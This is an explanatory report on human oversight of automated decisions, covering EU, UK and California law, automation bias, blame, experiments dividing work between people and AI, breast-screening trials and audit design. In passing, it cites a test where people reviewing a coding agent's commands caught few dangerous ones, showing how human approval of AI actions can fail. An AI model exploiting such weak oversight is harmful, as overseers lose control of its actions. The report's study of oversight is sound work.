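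The ruling doesn't explain how to measure reliance. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court took its description of lenders' behaviour from the German court that had referred the case. A high refusal rate among applicants with poor scores doesn't by itself show that lenders rely on the score. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 such applicants. If its staff would have refused 95 of them without seeing a score, the score added only two refusals, but if they would have refused 50, it added 47.

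The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new rule, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Anyone judging whether there was must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, the automated evaluation of traits such as someone's reliability or performance at work. The new rule addresses rubber-stamping more directly than the EU's wording does, though the Act doesn't define "meaningful" and leaves ministers to settle particular cases by regulation.

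The UK rule is also more permissive in one respect. Unless a decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records, an organisation can generally automate it fully if it tells people about the decision, lets them respond and contest it, and gives them access to human intervention.

### What the AI Act expects of overseers

The AI Act divides responsibility between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. *Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. *Article 26* requires the organisation using it to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions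 for policing and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. The AI Act originally set them to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer that starts using a scoring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without having to meet these duties.

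Article 14 also names automation bias. Suppliers must enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and worry that suppliers will treat displaying a warning as enough to meet this duty. They argue for a stricter reading because the same article requires effective oversight.

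A warning doesn't give an overloaded reviewer more time to check each case. The employer controls the reviewer's workload, but Article 14 makes the supplier responsible for enabling awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that employers should be responsible too, because Article 26 requires them to provide training and support.

The article doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which caused most of the avoidable errors among the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the omission could reflect a choice to accept some human error so that people keep making the decisions. But those harmed by the errors may disagree with that choice.

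Enforcement will also be difficult. One bad approval doesn't prove automation bias, because careful reviewers make mistakes too, and in many cases nobody knows what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine the conditions of the review, such as how quickly decisions followed one another. The automatic logs may help, but Article 26 doesn't generally require overseers to record their reasons. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many organisations think an organisational chart is enough evidence of oversight.

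### California's rule on dismissals

SB 947 bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate its output. The enacted text, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, doesn't define "primarily". The law covers scores, classifications and recommendations from statistics or data analysis as well as from AI, so it applies to fairly simple tools.

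The reviewer can use personnel files, colleagues' assessments, witness interviews or examples of the employee's work, but the law also allows the reviewer to use the data that produced the score. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), the bill's June draft would have required an "independent investigation" and given workers a copy of up to 12 months of their data. The enacted law requires only corroboration and a description of the data.

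If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. An employee who is disciplined or dismissed must receive a notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated its output. The notice must also name someone to contact, but the law creates no right of appeal.

In a dispute, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This gives employers a good reason to keep records, even without an explicit duty. However, the wording that shifts the burden of proof mentions only "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the same sentence later refers to termination. The mismatch seems to be left over from an earlier draft, and an employer might argue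 that the burden doesn't shift for a dismissal that wasn't disciplinary.

The penalty is $500 per violation. Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted by SmarterArticles, says workers can't sue under the law and must depend on the government to enforce it.

### One dismissal under two laws

Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore shows why the details of a human review matter. SmarterArticles cites a 2018 letter in which the company's lawyer wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said supervisors could override the system. The site had about 2,500 full-time workers, and Amazon dismissed about 300 for inefficiency in roughly a year. These figures don't show how often a supervisor examined a case or rejected the system's output.

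Suppose a different warehouse expects its staff to handle 100 parcels an hour. Software gives one worker a score of 78 and recommends dismissal. The worker handled 104 parcels an hour, but a faulty scanner missed a quarter of them. The dismissal needs a manager's approval.

| What the manager does | Under Article 22 of the GDPR | Under SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs without opening the file | Very likely still a solely automated decision | Not enough |
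| Checks the scanner log, sees 78 again, and signs | Uncertain | Possibly enough |
| Talks to the worker, tests the scanner, and can reject the recommendation | Very likely a human decision | A proper review, after which the employer may not use the score |

The manager who checks the log learns almost nothing new, because the score and the log come from the same scanner. This check could catch a calculation error, but not an error in the data.

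An employer in California could still argue that the manager had corroborated the score, because the law allows the use of the same data. A court might decide that corroboration requires more, but the employer could reply that legislators had removed the words "independent investigation". The worker would then receive a notice that a human had confirmed the score, and might learn about the missing parcels only by asking for a description of the data.

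In the EU, the outcome would depend on how much the manager's review influenced the decision. If the warehouse dismissed nearly everyone the software flagged, the worker could use the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the decision was in effect automated. But that ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another, so it would apply more directly if an outside supplier, rather than the employer, calculated the productivity score. Even an automated decision could be lawful under one of the exceptions. If that exception were contract or consent, the worker would have a right to human intervention and could then mention the scanner.

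Complying with the AI Act wouldn't settle whether a decision is automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still be automated when a trained overseer has formal power to change it, because the classification depends on how decisive the score was.

### Rules that assume people can do the job

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, thinks most rules of this kind start from a mistaken assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that people be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and others required "meaningful" human input.

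Green first objects that people generally can't do what these policies expect, because they often can't tell when to override an algorithm. Green also finds little evidence that explanations and training, which are meant to make oversight meaningful, reliably do so.

The second objection is that oversight rules can make a bad tool seem acceptable. Suppose a benefits agency wants to use software that would wrongly accuse 100 people of fraud each year, and it answers critics by promising that an official will review every accusation. If officials catch errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, 86 of the 100 false accusations will stand. The promise helps the agency adopt the software, but the review doesn't make the software much safer, and the agency can blame the official when an accusation turns out to be false.

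Green therefore proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The evidence on overrides partly supports the first objection. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm, but hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores. An agency can't know in advance which result it will get, so it has a strong reason to test its own arrangement first.

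The main drawback of Green's rule is delay. The Colorado child-protection trial ran for 17 months, and if a county had to finish such a trial before adopting a useful tool, some children would go without the tool's protection in the meantime. Decisions made without a tool also rarely have to pass a similar test. A fair version of the rule would compare the tool and its overseers with current practice, and would allow a limited trial to produce the evidence. The rule would also need adapting for private employers, because the public has no obvious way to approve their software.

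### Different reasons to involve a person

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) make a related criticism, without taking a side on whether people or algorithms should decide. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into the trap when they add a human to supply something an algorithm lacks, such as a sense of context, and expect to get the strengths of both. They may instead get slow decisions from a tired person who defers to the machine. In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

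Lawmakers also tend not to specify what the person is for. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles.

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias, or results that don't suit the situation |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected |
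| Accountability | Answer for the decision |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone has considered them |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a human |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

The roles need different working conditions. The warehouse manager needs independent data to correct a productivity score, has to understand the score to give reasons, and has to listen to the worker to protect the worker's dignity. A pause before every dismissal would provide friction without requiring any of these. The roles can also conflict, since providing friction means slowing decisions down, and stopping a dangerous machine requires acting fast.

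SB 947 mainly gives the reviewer a corrective role. Article 14 gives overseers both a corrective and a resilience role, because they must be able to override an output and stop the system. The GDPR's right to express a view and contest a decision comes closer to a dignitary role. Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state the role and then regulate the technology, the person and the organisation together. They cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have had some success with this approach.

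### Who takes the blame

Accountability can be misplaced when the person who answers for a decision had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, she argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and the company behind it.

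One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators misunderstood the situation and made the accident worse, and much of the blame went to them rather than to the design of the control room.

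The warehouse manager could end up in the same position. A supplier chose the model, the company set the target, and nobody maintained the scanner. The manager signed the dismissal, but had perhaps a minute to decide and a log with the wrong numbers. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight can create an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

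Albright's theory about Kentucky's judges seems to imply the opposite, since a recommendation there may have protected judges from blame. Both can be true, because an elected judge who follows official advice can cite it in public, while an employee whose job is to catch the system's errors may be blamed for approving one. Elish relies on case studies, which show how blame can be misplaced but not how often it is. Some overseers would still deserve much of the blame, such as a manager who had an hour, good evidence and the authority to refuse but signed without looking.

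### What accuracy doesn't measure

One reply to Green is that catching errors is only one purpose of human review. Suppose software decides benefit claims with 95% accuracy, and adding an official doesn't change that. Claimants may still be better off if they can explain their situation to someone, hear reasons they can challenge, and know who is responsible for the decision. Even someone whose claim is rightly refused can reasonably want these things.

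There is also a legal argument for this view. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that only another legal procedure can check whether a court's judgment is correct. When a judge decides how much punishment someone deserves, a fair hearing is therefore part of what makes the sentence acceptable. A later arrest could show that the judge misjudged the risk, but not that the sentence was unjust.

This is a good reason to keep people involved in some decisions, but it doesn't justify having someone merely sign off on them. A manager who never speaks to the worker does nothing for the worker's dignity, and an appeal is of little use if the person hearing it can't change the result. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight depends on relationships among people, including those between professionals and the people their decisions affect. These relationships take time, as does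 checking for errors.

These purposes also do not always require a human in every decision. A benefits office could let software approve straightforward claims without human review, and offer everyone it refuses a meeting with an official who has the time and authority to reverse the decision.

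## How to design human oversight that can be checked

A benefits office that uses selective automation lets software approve straightforward claims and sends the rest to people. The office can't choose which claims to automate just by checking where the software is fairly confident, because people might be even more accurate on those claims. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026; first released in 2025) therefore proposes a rule that compares the algorithm's accuracy with the measured accuracy of people using it.

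### A rule for dividing the cases

The rule applies to yes-or-no questions. Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that the answer is yes. An AI deciding alone says yes when x is above one half and no when it is below, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the share of cases that people get right when they see the probability x. The organisation measures V(x) by showing people the AI's probabilities for cases with known answers. It then lets the AI decide whenever

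max(x, 1 − x) > V(x),

and otherwise gives the case to a person, who also sees x.

The researchers tested the rule on fact-checking, where x is the probability that a statement is true. When people saw a probability of 57%, they classified an estimated 64% of statements correctly. The AI alone would get 57% right, so people should decide these cases. When people saw a probability of 81%, they got about 79% right. The AI alone would get 81% right, so the AI should decide those.

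Anyone could have matched the AI on the second group by answering "true" every time. People who got only 79% right must have rejected more correct answers than wrong ones. The researchers call this under-response to the AI.

The rule works regardless of why people make mistakes, but it assumes that their accuracy depends only on the probability they see. That assumption would be false if, for example, the wording of the advice also affected their accuracy.

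### The fact-checking experiment

In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20. The probabilities came from GPT-4o, a leading language model in mid-2024, which had no web access. The researchers used the participants' answers to estimate V(x). Under the rule, this estimate meant automating statements with a probability below 33% or above 69%.

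In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tried five arrangements, judging eight statements under each. The table also includes the AI's accuracy alone.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | No advice | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI | – | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No advice | 74.7% |
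| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than leaving them all to either one. But once the AI was deciding the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the others added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). People learn little from a probability near 50%. The AI's advice helped much more when people had to decide every case.

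People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. This only slightly reduced the quality of their own research. Trusting that research too much was a bigger problem. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would add only 0.1, though they hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

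By contrast, the 227 radiologists in the earlier experiment mainly gave the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice. An organisation should therefore measure V(x) with its own staff.

For every arrangement, the accuracy predicted from the first stage was within 1.6 points of the accuracy measured in the second. This is good evidence that the method can compare arrangements without testing them all. The largest error was for people without advice, who did better than predicted. Statements that were easy for the AI were probably easier for people too, which the method doesn't account for.

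The best division of work also changes as AI improves. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model with web access, would get 86.4% of the statements right alone. The rule would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but overall accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people judged every statement with the model's advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures assume that people respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

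### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses simple accuracy, which counts all errors equally, so it can go wrong when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a child-protection agency has 100 reports with x = 24%, where "yes" means the child is in danger, and people get 73% of them right. The AI would get 76% right by answering no every time, so the rule automates these reports. But if missing a child in danger is four times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, the AI's 24 errors, all of them missed children, could do more harm than people's 27.

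| Who decides | Children in danger missed | Unnecessary investigations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, always answering no | 24 | 0 | 96 |
| AI, always answering yes | 0 | 76 | 76 |
| Cautious workers | 7 | 20 | 48 |
| Less cautious workers | 20 | 7 | 87 |

Both groups of workers make 27 errors, so they have the same V(x). Yet the cautious workers do better than either automatic policy, and the others do worse than investigating everyone. The agency therefore needs to measure the two kinds of error separately, which the method allows as long as the agency can observe both.

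That condition rules out a simple version of the rule for bail, because a court can't tell how accurate a judge is about people who stay in jail. The rule also leaves out a person's right to have a human decide and the value of being heard. An office that cares about these could automate only approvals, even if its software were also more accurate at refusing claims.

If people must decide every case, an organisation can still choose when to advise them. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this in an online experiment where each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow recommendations only when they are unsure. Participants who used it did better than both people without advice and any algorithm alone.

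The fact-checking experiment, by contrast, gave no reason to withhold a probability from the person deciding. The difference may come from the form of the advice, since a recommendation to hire can push someone towards an answer more strongly than a probability does. Neither experiment compared the two forms directly.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The medical researchers Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol also favour dividing the work, in an editorial covered by RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. They argue that doctors don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves, and suggest giving AI and doctors either separate parts of the task or separate cases.

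A large Swedish trial did this without letting AI make any final decisions. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The software gave a risk score and, for scores of 8 or more, also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score throughout, but they looked at the images first without the marks and then with them. They were instructed to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false, but the decision was always theirs.

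The table combines the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with the workload and detection figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The trial enrolled about 106,000 women.

| | With AI | Without AI |
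|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The third row depends on the number of cancers that screening missed. In the AI group, about 82 cancers were diagnosed after a negative screening result, so screening found 338 of 420. Researchers could count the missed cancers because they followed women for about two years whether or not a radiologist had called them back, which largely avoids the selective labels problem.

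The trial is strong evidence that this arrangement can find more cancers at screening with 44% fewer readings, but weaker evidence that it prevents later cancers. The rate of later cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the researchers' standard of being no more than 20% worse. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have caused harm.

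The trial also cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks. All the readings took place at one unit, where nearly all the radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging. But studies elsewhere also found higher detection rates with AI. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings when Denmark's programme introduced AI, and a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither comparison was randomised.

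### Changing what people see, and when

When people and an algorithm divide the work, people still have to decide some cases. Designers often try to improve those decisions by making people judge each case before they see the algorithm's advice, by explaining the advice, or by showing how uncertain it is.

Having people make their own judgment before they see the algorithm's advice, a form of cognitive forcing, reduced a racial gap in Green and Chen's experiment with the public, but physicians who did this in the heart-sound trial did worse. A stronger version never shows people the advice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had been concerned. This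 did better than two radiologists alone and kept the AI's mistakes from influencing their first readings. However, it requires more labour than the Swedish arrangement, because two people still read every examination.

The evidence that explanations help is weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from them, and only a few results suggest that they work when people also get feedback. Gaube and colleagues warn that an explanation doesn't guarantee that someone will understand the system or intervene at the right time. They cite an experiment on choosing job candidates in which explanations did not reduce the harm from wrong advice. An explanation may still help a claimant contest a decision, but an agency shouldn't count it as protection against errors without testing it.

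A display of uncertainty should at least help people see when to look more closely. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw a probability did better than people without advice, and showing three broad levels of probability worked as well as showing exact figures. But people still overrode the AI too often when its confidence was high, even if the probability they saw was accurate.

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person different scores, a kind of uncertainty that probabilities usually don't show. In the university admissions experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one model on a single year of applications and another on two years. The models' scores differed by an average of 1.5 points on the ten-point scale. Officers saw one score, chosen at random, and didn't know which model it came from.

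Among applicants whose scores differed, about 4.4% got in when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21), but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.1. Because so few applicants got in, a rise of 1.1 points would improve someone's chances by about a quarter. The experiment shows that officers didn't simply follow the score, but it doesn't rule out an effect that would matter to applicants.

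It also didn't test an uncertainty display, because no officer learned that the models disagreed. To test one, a university could show both scores for some randomly chosen applicants and see whether officers spend longer on those files or decide differently.

### Keeping evidence of what happened

None of these measures works reliably, so an organisation needs to find out whether its own human oversight works reliably. Reviewable oversight leaves enough evidence for others to check whether it worked.

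*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) bases its approach on English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Courts reviewing these decisions generally consider whether the official followed a proper process, for example by taking into account all the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones, rather than whether the outcome was right. If the official used a model, a court can often check this by looking at which facts went into the model and what the official did with the result, without knowing how the model works internally.

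The framework covers four stages. An agency first commissions a system, and should record why it wants one and what risks it expects. Developers then build the model, and should record choices such as using school grades as a stand-in for success. Next, staff use the system to make decisions. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens at this stage, because daily practice often differs from the manual. For example, some judges who were supposed to consult Pennsylvania's sentencing tool didn't know where to find its recommendation. Finally, investigators audit the decisions made with the system, and should record what they found and what changed as a result.

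A proper process can still produce bad decisions, so an audit also has to look at results. Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They divide oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one report, a safety officer might look for patterns across many reports, and a compliance officer might require the hospital to retrain the model. When they applied their template to a hiring system, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other.

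Neither framework prescribes one form for every decision. A useful record for a benefits office whose software recommends paying or refusing claims might look like this.

| What to record | Example | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and model version | Both parties' forms, wage records, version 3.2 | Whether the data were right, and whether an update changed the results |
| First judgement, saved before any advice appears | Pay, 70% sure | What the officer would have done alone |
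| Advice shown | Refuse, 81% | Whether the advice was right and the officer saw it |
| Final decision | Pay | Whether the officer followed or overrode the advice |
| Reason for any override | Employer's form has the wrong leaving date | Whether the officer knew something the software didn't |
| Time spent | 50 seconds before the advice, 3 minutes after | Whether the officer had time to check |
| Later outcome | Second reviewer agrees | Whether the decision was right |

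This goes beyond the automatic logs that the EU's AI Act requires. Recording a first judgement takes time and may change the final decision, as it did in the heart-sound trial. The office could ask for a first judgement in a random fifth of cases and check whether final decisions are better or worse in those cases than in the rest.

### Testing the people and the software together

A record of ordinary cases shows how often officers override the software, but not how many of its errors they miss. Auditors could use four tests to find out.

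To plant an error, auditors put a closed claim with a known answer into an officer's queue with a wrong recommendation. Because the claim is closed, nobody's benefits depend on the officer's decision. Anthropic's test of people approving a coding agent's commands worked in a similar way. Auditors should also plant claims with correct recommendations, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, or the test will measure only how well officers spot obvious mistakes.

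In a blind second review, another officer decides a random sample of real claims without seeing the software's advice or the first decision. If the two officers disagree, a third settles the case after looking at the evidence more thoroughly. The sample must include claims where the first officer agreed with the software, because any software errors that officer missed are among those claims.

Auditors can then check whether more than half of the overrides in each group of claimants were right. If not, the overrides did not raise accuracy for that group. Auditors should also count harsh and lenient overrides separately, because the total can hide unequal treatment.

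Finally, the software can withhold its advice on a small random share of claims. Comparing these claims with the rest shows whether the advice improves decisions. If only a tenth of claims come without advice, officers keep nearly the same habits as in ordinary use, which reduces the distortion that Wang and Baiocchi describe. But officers may have lost skill by relying on the software, so the comparison can't show how they would perform if they had never used it.

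### One month's audit

Suppose the office handles 5,000 claims in a month and withholds the software's advice on 500 of them. Before introducing the software, the office promised that its officers would catch at least half of the software's errors. Auditors plant 200 claims, arrange blind reviews of 400 claims with advice and 400 without, and check another 200 overrides.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
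| Planted wrong recommendations that officers rejected | 31 of 100 |
| Planted right recommendations that officers rejected | 7 of 100 |
| Correct decisions without advice | 330 of 400 |
| Correct decisions with advice | 350 of 400 |
| Correct recommendations on those same 400 claims | 352 of 400 |
| Correct overrides, claimants without an interpreter | 58 of 100 |
| Correct overrides, claimants with an interpreter | 36 of 100 |

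The advice seems to help. Officers with it were right in 87.5% of cases, compared with 82.5% without it, although the 95% confidence interval for this gain runs from about 0 to 10 percentage points. But the officers' review adds nothing to the software's accuracy. They overrode 40 of the 400 recommendations, fixing 19 errors and creating 21, so

correct decisions = 352 + 19 − 21 = 350.

They also caught only 31% of the planted errors, well below the promised half.

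The office should decide what would trigger suspension before it sees any results, and the trigger should allow for chance variation. Suppose the office runs three tests a month and acts on any result so poor that it would occur by chance only one time in 40. Even if performance exactly met every standard, the office would have about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With a threshold of one in 1,000, that chance falls to about 4%.

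For 100 planted errors and a standard of one half, the stricter limit requires a suspension when officers catch 34 or fewer, so a result of 31 leads to one. The 36 correct overrides for claimants with an interpreter are a slightly less unlikely result. A count that low would occur about once in 300 audits if half of such overrides were really correct, so it should trigger an investigation rather than a suspension. Auditors could begin by checking whether officers are misreading translated statements and whether most of the wrong overrides are refusals.

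Turning off the software's advice would probably lead to about five more wrong decisions in every 100 claims. The failure is in the officers' checking, so the office should instead suspend refusals approved by only one officer. Until the catch rate recovers, each claim that the software recommends refusing could go to two officers, who would decide it without seeing the advice.

The records can also help find the cause. If the typical time per claim fell from 90 seconds to 35 when a backlog built up, the office needs more staff or fewer claims per officer. If the time stayed the same but officers began missing errors after a software update, the new version may be making mistakes that are harder to see.

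Organizations should stop giving staff the algorithm's advice if decisions are clearly worse with it than without it. They should also stop at once if a serious fault appears, such as the one in Allegheny County that replaced families' histories with zeros. Waiting for a monthly audit would leave people exposed to an error that staff already know about.

### Cost, self-protection and surveillance

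These tests add a lot of work. Even before any third reviews, the audit adds 1,200 readings to a month of 5,000 claims, or 24%. Cutting every sample to a quarter would reduce this to 6% but double the margins of error. With only 25 planted errors, officers who really catch half of all errors would still catch 8 or fewer about one time in 19, so the office would have to combine several months of results before acting. A small court would have the same problem and might need to pool its results with other courts. Automation could free up time for some of the auditing. The AI group in the Swedish trial needed about 48,000 fewer readings than the other group, and a screening programme could use a few thousand of those for blind reviews.

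Staff may also write records to protect themselves. If only an override requires a reason, agreeing with the software becomes easier, and an officer may accept advice they think is wrong. The office could reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements. Officers might still paste in the same safe phrase, so auditors should check whether the reasons match the evidence in the file. Staff are unlikely to keep honest records if managers punish every recorded mistake. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can also reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

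The record could also be used to control staff. An employer that logs the seconds spent on each claim has most of the data it needs to rank officers by speed, much as the warehouse software ranked workers. One safeguard is to give individual times only to auditors, give managers team averages, and delete the individual times after a fixed period. This makes it harder for managers to identify an officer who needs training, but auditors could offer that help privately.

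Claimants have privacy interests too, because the record may contain health or family details. Cobbe and colleagues warn that law enforcement agencies may take an interest in such records, and that storing everything can make the useful facts hard to find. They recommend keeping only what reviewers are likely to need, restricting access and logging who looks at it.

### When nobody learns the right answer

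The hardest objection is that some outcomes never become known. A second officer's opinion can't confirm that a decision was right, because both officers may make the same mistake, as the intensive-care clinicians often did when they reviewed an AI agent's predictions. The benefits office could fully investigate a small random sample of refused claims and interview the claimants. This would cost more than having another officer read the file, but it could reveal facts that neither officer had seen.

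A bail court has fewer options because it can't plant cases with known answers when nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. It could plant factual errors in practice files, such as a missing conviction, and see whether judges notice. It could also withhold the recommendation in randomly chosen hearings, as Dane County did. Auditors could then use the method Ben-Michael and colleagues applied there to estimate how the recommendation changed the judge's error rate, even without knowing which jailed defendants would have stayed out of trouble.
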